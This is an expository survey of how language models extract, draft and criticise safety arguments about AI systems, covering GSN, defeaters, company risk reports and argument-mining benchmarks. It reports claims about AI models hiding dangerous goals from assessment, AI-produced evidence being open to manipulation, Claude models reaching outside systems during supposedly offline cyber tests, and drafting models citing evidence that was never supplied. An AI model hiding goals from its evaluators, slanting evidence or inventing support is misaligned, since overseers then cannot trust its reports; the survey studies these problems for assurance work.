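# Can Language Models Reliably Write and Criticise Safety Arguments About Other Models?

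## What a safety argument is and which jobs a language model can do in it

A safety argument is a set of claims, reasoning and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is a written safety argument that someone else uses to make a decision, such as whether to license a reactor, certify an aircraft or release an AI model. The broader term "assurance case" also covers security and reliability. Safety cases are decades older than modern AI, but since 2024 AI developers and governments have tried to adapt them to the most capable AI systems. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help draft these arguments, look for flaws in them and sift the evidence. Sometimes the system being assessed is another language model. If the help is good, people can oversee systems too complicated for them to check unaided, but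 otherwise they end up trusting one AI because of another AI's poor assessment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice of making safety arguments to 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry introduced it. The aerospace, car, healthcare and high-rise building industries adopted it later. The best-known example among medical devices is the infusion pump. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case when they seek clearance for a new pump.

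Safety arguments belong to a style of regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator must argue that its own plant or product meets it, instead of following a list of rules. This is flexible, but the party that wants the answer to be yes also writes the argument. When this goes wrong, the result is a document that rubber-stamps a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety". The usual remedy is to start the argument early. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with the design and continue until decommissioning, and they criticise AI safety cases for beginning with a finished model and a set of tests. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes did not crash.

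*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result or a formal proof. The argument is the rule for inferring a claim from evidence or from smaller claims. In the paper's classical example, the top claim is that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe, and engineers break it into smaller claims about components, processes and operating conditions.

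Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Rectangles hold goals, which are the claims. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal breaks into sub-goals. Circles hold solutions, which point to the evidence. Rounded boxes hold context (which system, who uses it and under what conditions), and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal down to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has developed yet.

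Each solid arrow is a support relation, an assertion that one claim or piece of evidence gives reason to believe another claim. A support relation can fail even when the boxes at both ends are true, so reviewers have to check the arrows as well as the boxes. Writers sometimes skip the reasoning altogether. In one published AI framework, Feakins and colleagues found the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack resting directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

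The reasoning in a safety argument is harder to defend when the system is an AI. An aircraft's engineers specify what the control system should do and then verify that it does so, whereas developers train a language model and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues add that there is often no settled right answer to test against, and that a supplier may update a model after the assurance work is finished. Safety arguments about AI therefore rely less on proof and more on inference from tests. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts whether the engineers' methods carry over to advanced AI at all, since applying them raises unsolved scientific problems. Much of the worry about AI is about misuse, but Long notes that safety assurance usually deals with harm from intended use.

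### Model M

Suppose a developer wants to release a language model, Model M, and has to show that the model will not enable amateurs to carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer's safety case looks like this.

| Part | Statement | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Model M cannot give a novice meaningful help with a severe cyberattack | The three sub-claims together |
| Result claim | M failed a test of hazardous tasks | Scores and transcripts |
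| Elicitation claim | The testers drew out M's full ability | A record of the tools, prompts and number of attempts they gave it |
| Representativeness claim | The test represents the real task | Experts' comparison of the test with the steps of real attacks |

A context box would fix who counts as a novice, what counts as severe, and which version of M the case covers.

The result claim on its own proves little, because a capable model can fail a test if the testers did a poor job of drawing out its abilities or if the test measured something other than the capability in question. The elicitation and representativeness claims address these two possibilities, respectively.

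A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

One rebutting defeater for Model M is a controlled trial in which novices working with M broke into a replica of a hospital network, while novices with only a search engine did not. If the trial was sound, the top claim is false, whatever M scored on the test.

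An undercutting objection would be that the logs show the test software cut off each of M's commands after ten seconds, too soon for a network scan to finish. M would have failed with or without the skill, so its failure is no reason to think it harmless, though this doesn't show that M is dangerous either.

Whether an objection undercuts or rebuts depends on which box or arrow it attacks. The ten-second limit undercuts the step from the failed test to the top claim, but it rebuts the elicitation claim. Anyone marking a critic's objection has to identify its target before labelling it.

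M is a weak model by current standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. An inability claim would fail there, and for the generally available version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic relies on safeguards that block dangerous requests. But arguments about much stronger models still use the structure of the Model M argument, which presents a good test result and gives reasons to trust the test.

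### From borrowed idea to published reports

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers first assess the risk from each subsystem, such as a model together with the classifier that monitors its outputs, then assess the risk from interactions between subsystems, and summarise the result in GSN. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety cases could support both self-regulation by companies and government regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research agenda on safety cases the same year, and its researchers later published templates and sketches, including one for a cyber inability argument like Model M's.

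Unlike a template, the safety argument Anthropic published on 28 October 2025 is about a real product. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required it to write an "affirmative case" for safety once its models crossed a certain capability threshold. They had not crossed it, so the report was practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) looked mainly at the model Claude Opus 4 and assessed how likely it was to take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible, and knew of no such document from any other leading developer.

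They also chose not to call it a safety case, because that name might imply that they had met a level of risk fixed beforehand, when they were only giving their estimate of the current level. A safety case gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the risk meets a set level, whereas a risk report gives an estimate and leaves readers to decide what level is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with an argument in four numbered claims:

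1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, consistently pursued goals.
2. An assessment using simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring and outside testing found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-range planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

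The argument about Opus 4.6 closely resembles the one about Model M. An assessment that found nothing replaces the failed test, and the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden its goals replaces the elicitation claim. Anthropic did not think any one of the claims about goals was sufficient by itself.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the whole company instead of one model. It was the first under version 3 of the scaling policy, and Anthropic expects to issue one every three to six months. It assesses four kinds of risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Anthropic rated these risks from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and concluded that continuing its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion weighs benefits against risks, which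 a safety case in the strict sense does not do.

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and a second company-wide report, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), in the summer. The argument had grown by then. Its case about misaligned models, those whose goals or behaviour depart from what their developers intended, rests on eight claims, two of which split into four sub-claims each. One of the eight, that the company's list of threats is good enough, concerns the completeness of the argument itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the publication date as 14 August and notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing. A pure paper-safety exercise would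 be unlikely to have raised the estimate. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that by November the company was treating the update for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, as a "delta" on what came before.

Still, these are a company's arguments about its own products, and more and more people want somebody else to check them. The nonprofit evaluator METR already reviews parts of them, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the terms have let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says third parties should ultimately decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had the power since April to request outside reviews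 and approve the reviewers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own risk practices and public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI has backed mandatory independent verification in a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further, asking for qualified outside assessors and, for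 the most advanced models, compulsory government testing before release.

All of them want something that is hard to do at present. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that an outsider cannot confirm that the inspection software is the same system the developer ran, or that a transcript is complete. There is also a lot to read. The August risk report is 186 pages long, and the transcripts behind such reports run to millions.

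### The jobs

That volume is the practical reason to use language models. The phrase "use AI to check the safety case" covers at least seven different jobs, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another.

1. Extract. Read the developer's long report on M, find the claims, and work out which are offered in support of which.
2. Draft. Start from the test results and write the argument, down to the last box and arrow.
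3. Link. Take one claim, say the representativeness claim, and pick out of a pile of documents the ones that bear it out.
4. Object. Propose defeaters. A good critic would notice the ten-second limit.
5. Grade. Read the whole case and give it a mark, or a probability that M is safe.
6. Analyse evidence. Go through M's transcripts, or test M directly, and report how it behaves.
7. Advise a human judge. Criticise or debate the case in front of the person who has to decide.

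Anthropic already routinely uses language models to analyse evidence. Part of its safety argument about Opus 4.6 was that the model's training tasks were too narrow to reward power-seeking. The company had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, its full training code and had it score every training environment from 0 (no concern) to 100. No environment scored above 18, excluding a few where the grader failed to run. These scores are reassuring only to the extent that Opus 4.5 judges its successor's training fairly. Relying on them therefore raises the problem of circular trust, which means accepting that a model is safe on an argument that is credible only if that model, or one like it, can already be trusted. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that people should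 then treat key evidence as open to manipulation.

The other example is about scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases where Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. An AI agent searched for transcripts to scan and found roughly 141,000. The scan found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. No team of people could have read that many transcripts. But someone reading the first search's results could not have known that it had missed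 some.

### Four measures

Researchers score the first few jobs by comparing a language model's output with an answer key written by people. Suppose experts have marked 20 claims in Model M's safety case. A language model marks 16 passages as claims, and 12 match the experts'.

- Precision is the share of the model's marks that are right: 12 / 16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the experts' claims that the model found: 12 / 20 = 0.60.
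- F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A safety reviewer should often give recall more weight, because a missed defeater may let a dangerous model through, while a false alarm wastes an hour.

The quality of the answer key depends on the judgement of the people who made it. Fleiss' kappa measures how far three or more raters agree beyond chance. Suppose three experts each judge whether ten support relations in M's case hold. They are unanimous on seven and split two to one on the other three, so a randomly chosen pair of experts agrees on a relation 80% of the time. Of all their verdicts, 70% are "holds" and 30% are "does not hold", so chance would produce 58% agreement (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

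- Fleiss' kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could be: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low despite high agreement. If three experts all accept seventeen of twenty links and exactly one expert doubts each of the other three, pairs of experts agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. In a safety case where most links are sound, a poor kappa may therefore mean only that bad links are rare. A high kappa doesn't show that the experts are right, since they may agree because they share a blind spot.

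## Extracting claims and their relations from text

A safety case drawn in GSN shows which claims rest on which evidence, but readers of a prose risk report have to work that out themselves. Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims, premises and their relations from text. A premise is a statement the author gives as a reason to believe or doubt a claim. Language models are fairly good at finding claims and premises but much worse at finding which ones are connected. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from student essays, debates and summaries of medical trials.

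Researchers usually divide the work into four steps. Suppose a report on Model M contains this passage:

> We ran the hazardous-task test in March. Model M failed all forty tasks, so it cannot give a novice meaningful help with a severe cyberattack. However, the test software cut off each of M's commands after ten seconds.

1. Split the text into units. There are four here, because the middle sentence contains both M's failure and the conclusion about novices.
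2. Label each unit as a claim, a premise or neither. The conclusion about novices is the claim. The failed tasks and the ten-second limit are premises. The date of the test is neither, so it drops out.
3. Find the related pairs. Three units make six ordered pairs. (Order matters, because the failed tasks support the conclusion and the conclusion doesn't support the failed tasks.) Two of the six are related, since the failed tasks and the ten-second limit both bear on the conclusion.
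4. Label each related pair as support or attack. The failed tasks support the conclusion and the ten-second limit attacks it.

If the only labels are "support" and "attack", the ten-second limit, which is an undercutting defeater, can't be distinguished from a rebutting one. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) address this by asking the model whether each attack is aimed at a statement or at an inference. Their system is a series of prompts to OpenAI's GPT models, and they tested it on 42 short arguments from a textbook. Two raters gave its handling of undercuts 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained undercuts.

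Even a perfect extraction would record only what the author offers as support, not whether that support is good. This is also true when a language model wrote the safety case.

### Finding the claims and premises

Scores for splitting a text into units range from terrible to excellent. Caputo, Greco and La Cava (2026), in *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three small open models, which means they trained them further on labelled examples, using 402 student essays and 659 abstracts of medical trials. They conclude that the models mark units about as well as human experts. Their precision and recall are averages over the units that they could match to an expert's, so a unit the model missed entirely does not lower either number. They also report a word-by-word score that does fall when a model misses a unit, and on the essays the number of units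 the models found correlated at about 0.9 with the number the experts found.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines 33 older datasets into 46 tasks, reports much lower scores. On splitting web discussions into units, GPT-4.1 got an F1 of 0.21 from a prompt alone, and the best fine-tuned model got only 0.27. The texts are messier than essays, and ArgBench also counts a unit as correct only if it matches the human one exactly, so a unit with one extra word counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

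An extra word in a unit wouldn't matter to a safety reviewer. When Pirozelli and colleagues had a person compare the system's units with the textbook's and ignore small differences in wording, F1 was 0.76. Recall was 0.73, so the system missed about a quarter of the units, though the arguments were only around fifty words long. Some of these units counted as missed only because the system had merged two sentences that the textbook kept apart.

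Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested the labelling step in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*. They asked language models to label sentences about topics such as nuclear energy as arguments for, arguments against or not arguments. GPT-5.2 was right 78% of the time, with an F1 of 0.77. Earlier kinds of neural network had F1 scores of 0.43 and then 0.58 on the same collection. The language models' most common mistake was to treat neutral sentences as arguments. In the passage about Model M, that would mean counting the date of the test as evidence. Asking the question in four wordings and taking a vote raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 80% and improved most of the weaker models by more.

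### Why links are harder

Suppose a safety case for Model M contains twenty statements. Each could be a reason for any of the other nineteen, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. If every statement except the top claim supports exactly one other, 19 of those pairs are real links and 361 are not.

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the real links between claims and wrongly reports a link for only 5% of the unrelated pairs.

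- True links found: 0.90 × 19 ≈ 17
- False links reported: 0.05 × 361 ≈ 18
- Precision: 17 / (17 + 18) ≈ 0.49

So about half the arrows in the resulting diagram are wrong, even though the classifier gave the right answer for about 95% of the pairs. (A program that never reported a link at all would also be right 95% of the time.)

This gets worse as documents get longer, because the number of real links grows in proportion to the number of statements, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements. With 200 statements there are 39,800 pairs and 199 real links. The same classifier would find 179 of the real links and add about 1,980 false ones, so only about one in twelve of the links it reported would be real.

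Benchmarks can hide this problem. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) tests its models on pairs of statements, about 40% of which are unrelated, compared with 95% in the twenty-statement case. On 100 such pairs, the classifier above would report 54 true links and 2 false ones, a precision of 96%. A score for relations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test pairs were unrelated.

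In a safety review, a false support link also hides the kind of gap a reviewer is looking for, because it makes a claim look supported when the author offered nothing for it. So for support links, unlike defeaters, precision matters at least as much as recall.

Apart from the arithmetic, links are harder to recognise than claims because a model must understand two statements and whatever the author left unsaid between them, whereas it can often recognise a claim from the sentence alone. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), a study of debates, found that models given plain prompts tended to rely on superficial word cues.

 

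In that study, 18% of the attacks identified by prompting had a debater attacking their own argument, and 15% of the supports linked arguments by different people. Some of these may be genuine, since people occasionally undermine themselves or agree with an opponent. But the figures fell to 7% and 1% when the researchers also used the probabilities the model assigned to each label.

Mistakes in earlier steps carry over too. In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) applied every step except labelling units as claims or premises to transcripts of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They counted a unit as found if it overlapped at least half of the human-marked unit. Their best setup for links was Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, with five worked examples in the prompt. It found 64% of the units. A link can be found only if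 both of its units are, so if misses were independent, about 41% of the links (0.64 × 0.64) could have been found. The model found 22%, so on that assumption it lost roughly half of the available links when pairing units.

Bhargava and colleagues report that once the model had a correct pair, it was near-perfect at recognising support and good at recognising attack. Pietroń and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, which was right 92% of the time when it only had to say whether a text argued for or against a stated thesis.

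Pirozelli and colleagues' scores rose sharply when they supplied the correct units, so they conclude that the main bottleneck is the earlier step of splitting the text. But they counted only exact matches, which makes splitting look worse than it is. Even with the correct units, their system scored only 0.23 for identifying links in student essays.

| Task | Text | Model | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
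| Split, exact match | Student essays | GPT models, prompted | 0.33 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Split, exact match | Student essays | Trained system from 2022 | 0.85 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Split, half overlap | TV debates | Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 0.57 | Bhargava and colleagues |
| Label units, correct units supplied | Student essays | GPT models, prompted | 0.63 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
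| Label units, correct units supplied | Medical abstracts | GPT models, prompted | 0.62 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Find links, correct units supplied | Student essays | GPT models, prompted | 0.23 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Find links, correct units supplied | Medical abstracts | GPT models, prompted | 0.52 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Find links from raw text | Student essays | GPT models, prompted | 0.004 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
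| Find links from raw text | Student essays | Trained system from 2022 | 0.56 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Find and label links from raw text | TV debates | Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 0.29 | Bhargava and colleagues |

The F1 scores for TV debates are calculated from the precision and recall that Bhargava and colleagues report. The score of 0.004 comes from counting a link only if both its ends exactly match the units marked by humans.

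### Prompting or fine-tuning

On student essays, the trained system from 2022 beats the much newer GPT models by a wide margin. Pirozelli and colleagues report that their system beats the 2022 system by 12 points on links in medical abstracts, but theirs was given the correct units, while the 2022 system had to find them.

Prompting did better in other comparisons. On the *Question Time* debates, Bhargava and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller language models on 669 conversations, but these found only 6% of the links. Qwen did better on links when asked for the whole structure at once than when asked for the units first and the links afterwards.

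*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) gave models the correct argument units from student essays and tested whether they could tell if one unit in a paragraph supported another, attacked it or had no relation to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt alone, averaged an F1 of 0.58 across the three labels, while RoBERTa-large, an older model that had been fine-tuned, averaged 0.52. Most of the difference came from attacks, where Gemini scored 0.41 and RoBERTa 0.17, but the test contained only 42 attacks. RoBERTa was better at recognising unrelated pairs, scoring 0.79 against Gemini's 0.69. That could easily matter more than the average in a long document, where nearly every pair is unrelated.

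Baba and Chudziak also tried having models debate the label in front of a judge model. Debating every pair scored 0.56, worse than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro directly. Debating only the 14% of pairs where the first model had low confidence scored 0.585, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

These results are probably mixed because fine-tuning teaches a model the habits of one group of annotators, such as whether they count "I believe that" as part of the claim. This raises the model's score on texts those annotators labelled but may not help with texts labelled by others. In ArgBench, models that Ajjour and colleagues fine-tuned on splitting web discussions always did better at that task than the same models fine-tuned on the other 45 tasks. Safety reviewers lack a large set of labelled safety cases for fine-tuning, so for now they would have to rely on prompting.

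All the models in these tests have stronger successors, which will presumably score higher. But the answer keys limit these scores, because people disagree about which claims support which. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), annotators labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as support, attack or neither, and agreed 76.6% of the time. The study describes fair-to-moderate agreement as typical of the field. A model that scored far above the level of human agreement would probably have learned the annotators' quirks.

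### From essays to safety reports

There appears to be no benchmark for argument mining on safety cases, AI risk reports or similar long technical documents. ArgBench's sources include student essays, court cases, news, encyclopedia articles, debates and web forums, but no safety documents. The scores above are therefore only a rough guide, and there are good reasons to expect worse results on a real safety report.

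Argument mining systems often do badly on unfamiliar text. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained four small language models to tell arguments from other sentences and tested them across 17 datasets. The best scores averaged 0.79 for models trained and tested on the same dataset. When they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, 97% of the results fell below that average and 62% fell below 0.65.

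They then deleted the words that connect the parts of an argument, such as "because" and "therefore", along with other function words and punctuation. This removed about half of each sentence, yet three of the four models did almost as well as before on unfamiliar datasets. The models had apparently learned which subjects people argue about more than what an argument looks like. Such a model would do poorly at finding the claims in a risk report, where descriptions of test procedures and claims about safety use much the same vocabulary.

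These models were older and much smaller than the ones a safety reviewer would use today, so the exact scores don't carry over. Still, the results are discouraging on the dataset closest to a technical report, a set of computer graphics papers. The best score on it was 0.84 for a model trained on those papers, but 0.59 for one trained on the other sixteen datasets. Transfer worked better between similar kinds of writing. For example, a model trained on scientific literature about sustainable development scored 0.82 on medical abstracts.

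Larger models also find fewer links when the text differs from their examples. Bhargava and colleagues took the Qwen setup that had worked best on *Question Time*, where it found 22% of the links, and ran it with the same examples on other text. It found 8% of the links in conversations from a collaborative mystery game and 17% in Reddit comments about the 2016 US presidential debates, which are closer to *Question Time* in subject and style. Fine-tuning can also fall short on specialised documents. *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments* (2025) reports that neither prompting nor fine-tuning large models could beat a smaller model trained on legal text from the start.

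Length is probably the bigger obstacle. Bhargava and colleagues left out conversations longer than 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), which is two or three pages. About a quarter of the links in the Reddit and mystery-game conversations connected points at least three sentences apart, and the models mostly missed these and linked neighbouring sentences instead. Baba and Chudziak, following earlier work on essays, looked only for links within a paragraph. That is a sensible way to reduce false links in an essay, but a safety report on Model M might make the elicitation claim on page 10 and put the record of tools and attempts in an appendix on page 150. A search within paragraphs would miss the important link between them.

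Claims and relations are easier to extract from safety reports than from debates in some ways. Their writers want readers to follow the argument, so they number their claims, use headings, write things like "see Appendix C" and avoid sarcasm. An extraction system could use the cross-references to narrow down the 39,800 pairs, and current models can take in far longer documents than the ones in these tests. It's quite possible that a good model with a good prompt would do better on a well-organised risk report than on a television debate. This would be fairly easy to test, because some safety cases come with both a written text and a GSN diagram, and the claims and relations extracted from the text could be checked against the diagram.

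Another risk is that a model can hide gaps in an argument by filling them in. Authors often leave premises unstated, and Pirozelli and colleagues' system can supply them. Suppose the report on Model M goes straight from "M failed the test" to "M is harmless". A model reconstructing the argument might add "the testers drew out M's full ability", since the argument needs that premise. The diagram would then look complete, although the developer never made that claim or gave evidence for it. Pirozelli and colleagues draw the added premises in grey. In a safety review, those grey boxes may be the most useful part of the diagram, because each marks something the developer still has to argue for.

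## Drafting a safety argument

To draft a safety argument, a model starts from test results and design documents and has to decide what to claim and which evidence supports it, whereas in extraction it recovers an argument somebody has already made. Language models can write safety arguments that look right, and with enough source material their drafts resemble those written by experts. But nearly every study measures that resemblance, and hardly any check whether the drafted argument is sound.

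There are two main ways to draft a safety argument with a language model. One is free generation, in which the model gets a description of the system and writes the whole argument. The other is to have the model fill in a pattern, which is a template taken from earlier safety cases with blanks for the details of the new system.

### Free generation

An early test of free generation comes from Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*. Their prompt gave GPT-4 a role and then a series of questions with the answers already filled in. Adapted to Model M, it would look like this:

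- Role: a professional assistant to safety case developers.
- What is a safety case? A structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.
- What is the format? GSN.
- What is the system? Model M, a language model that can run commands on a computer.
- What is the objective? A convincing argument that M cannot give a novice meaningful help with a severe cyberattack.

The model replies in indented text, which a person or a program can turn into a GSN diagram. A draft for Model M might read:

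```
G1: Model M cannot give a novice meaningful help with a severe cyberattack
  S1: Argue over each way in which M could help
    G2: M lacks the skills
      Sn1: Results of the hazardous-task test
    G3: M refuses requests for attack tools
      Sn2: Red-team report
```

Nobody told the drafting model that M refuses anything, or that a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had written a report. Something similar happened in one version of an experiment by Sivakumar and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 for a safety case for an X-ray machine without giving it the machine's details. GPT-4 added a goal about complying with safety standards and cited certification documents and training records as evidence, though it couldn't have known whether they existed. The researchers counted the addition as valid. It would be sensible as a reminder of what evidence to gather, but a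 finished safety case that included it would be citing documents nobody had seen.

The prompt also sets the conclusion. A capable model told to write a convincing argument that the system is safe will try to do so even if it isn't.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's drafts with two published safety cases. The first has nine elements and supports the claim that an X-ray machine cannot give people too much radiation. The second has fourteen elements and covers a machine-learning component that uses tyre noise to detect whether a road is dry. They wrote four prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the system's details and the rules of GSN, and ran each prompt four times for each safety case, producing 32 drafts.

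Three raters scored the drafts for similarity to the published case, from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The averages were 3.0 for the tyre-noise component and 3.4 for the X-ray machine. The raters gave better scores, averaging 2.7 and 2.3 on a similar scale, for whether GPT-4's elements could reasonably have appeared in the published case. Including details of the system in the prompt improved the tyre-noise drafts by about 0.7 points, but helped the X-ray drafts only when the prompt left out the GSN rules.

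An automatic measure, cosine similarity, gave much more favourable results of 0.89 and 0.87 out of 1. To compute it, a program turns the two texts into lists of numbers, A and B, and divides A·B by |A| × |B|. In the simplest version, the numbers are word counts. "Model M failed the hazardous-task test" and "Model M passed the hazardous-task test" each have six words and share five, so their similarity is 5 / (√6 × √6) = 0.83, even though they mean opposite things.

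Sivakumar and colleagues calculated cosine similarity using BERT, an older language model that takes context into account, but the resulting scores still tend to be high for any two texts on the same subject. On the tyre-noise component, the prompt with the worst human rating (3.5) had the highest cosine similarity (0.90), while the one with the best rating (2.5) scored 0.895. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's safety cases are at best 80–90% correct, but that range seems to come from the cosine scores, since the raters didn't count errors.

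### Filling in a pattern

A pattern makes it harder to leave out a standard part of the argument. For Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, the first step was to rewrite GSN diagrams as predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the things named in their brackets. A pattern for Model M's argument could look like this, with the blanks in braces:

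```
Goal(G1, "{model} cannot give {attacker} meaningful help with {harm}")
Strategy(S1, "Argue from failed tests and the reasons to trust them")
Goal(G2, "{model} failed {test}")
Goal(G3, "Testers drew out {model}'s full ability on {test}")
Goal(G4, "{test} represents {real task}")
Solution(Sn1, "{record of tools, prompts and attempts}")
SupportedBy(G1, [S1], 0)
SupportedBy(S1, [G2, G3, G4], 1)
SupportedBy(G3, [Sn1], 2)
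HasMultiplicity(S1, [G2, G3, G4], 1 of *)
```

The second SupportedBy line means strategy S1, one level below the top, has three goals beneath it. HasMultiplicity means the three goals can repeat, once for each test the developer ran. Other predicates mark parts of the pattern as optional or as alternatives. The rules also allow only goals under a strategy, while a goal can have goals, strategies or evidence under it.

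The fullest version of the prompt contains the pattern, an explanation of GSN, information about the system, and a worked example that pairs another pattern with its finished case. The model fills in the blanks. For G3 it might write "Testers drew out Model M's full ability on the hazardous-task test" and cite the test log. Without the pattern, the model could easily have skipped that claim. But it would probably write the same words even if the log showed the software cutting off M's commands after ten seconds, unless it read the log closely and understood why the cutoff mattered.

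Odu and colleagues searched 92 studies for patterns published alongside finished cases and found five suitable systems. They used one, a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease, as the worked example and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on the other four. They ran each model five times on each system with each of eight combinations of supporting information, producing 320 drafts.

They also asked for safety and security cases without supplying the pattern or any other help. Those drafts had almost nothing in common with the published cases. The best median similarity was 0.23, and the best median character match was 0.05. The table gives GPT-4o's median scores for the most successful prompt, which combined the pattern, the worked example and information about the system. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The last column is the average rating two of the paper's authors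 gave the drafts for reasonableness, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

| System | Character match | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Underwater robot | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Instant-messaging server | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

The drafts for the underwater robot matched the published case eight times as closely, character by character, as the drafts for the messaging server did, yet the raters found them about equally reasonable. (GPT-4 Turbo's drafts for the messaging server did worse, at 3.6.)

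High scores may also come from the pattern's own wording. For the drone system, GPT-4o's character match was 0.82 when it was given only the pattern and the predicate rules, slightly higher than with the fuller prompt. Much of the published case was evidently boilerplate. Information about the system mattered far more for the infusion pump, where removing it from the fullest prompt cut GPT-4o's cosine similarity from 0.81 to 0.37.

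The models also had trouble with repeated parts. The human-written case for the underwater robot has 24 elements. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o produced a draft with 42 elements and GPT-4 Turbo produced one with 18. The pattern required "one or more" instances of a certain goal. The human author wrote three and left two undeveloped. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one, and GPT-4o wrote three and developed them all.

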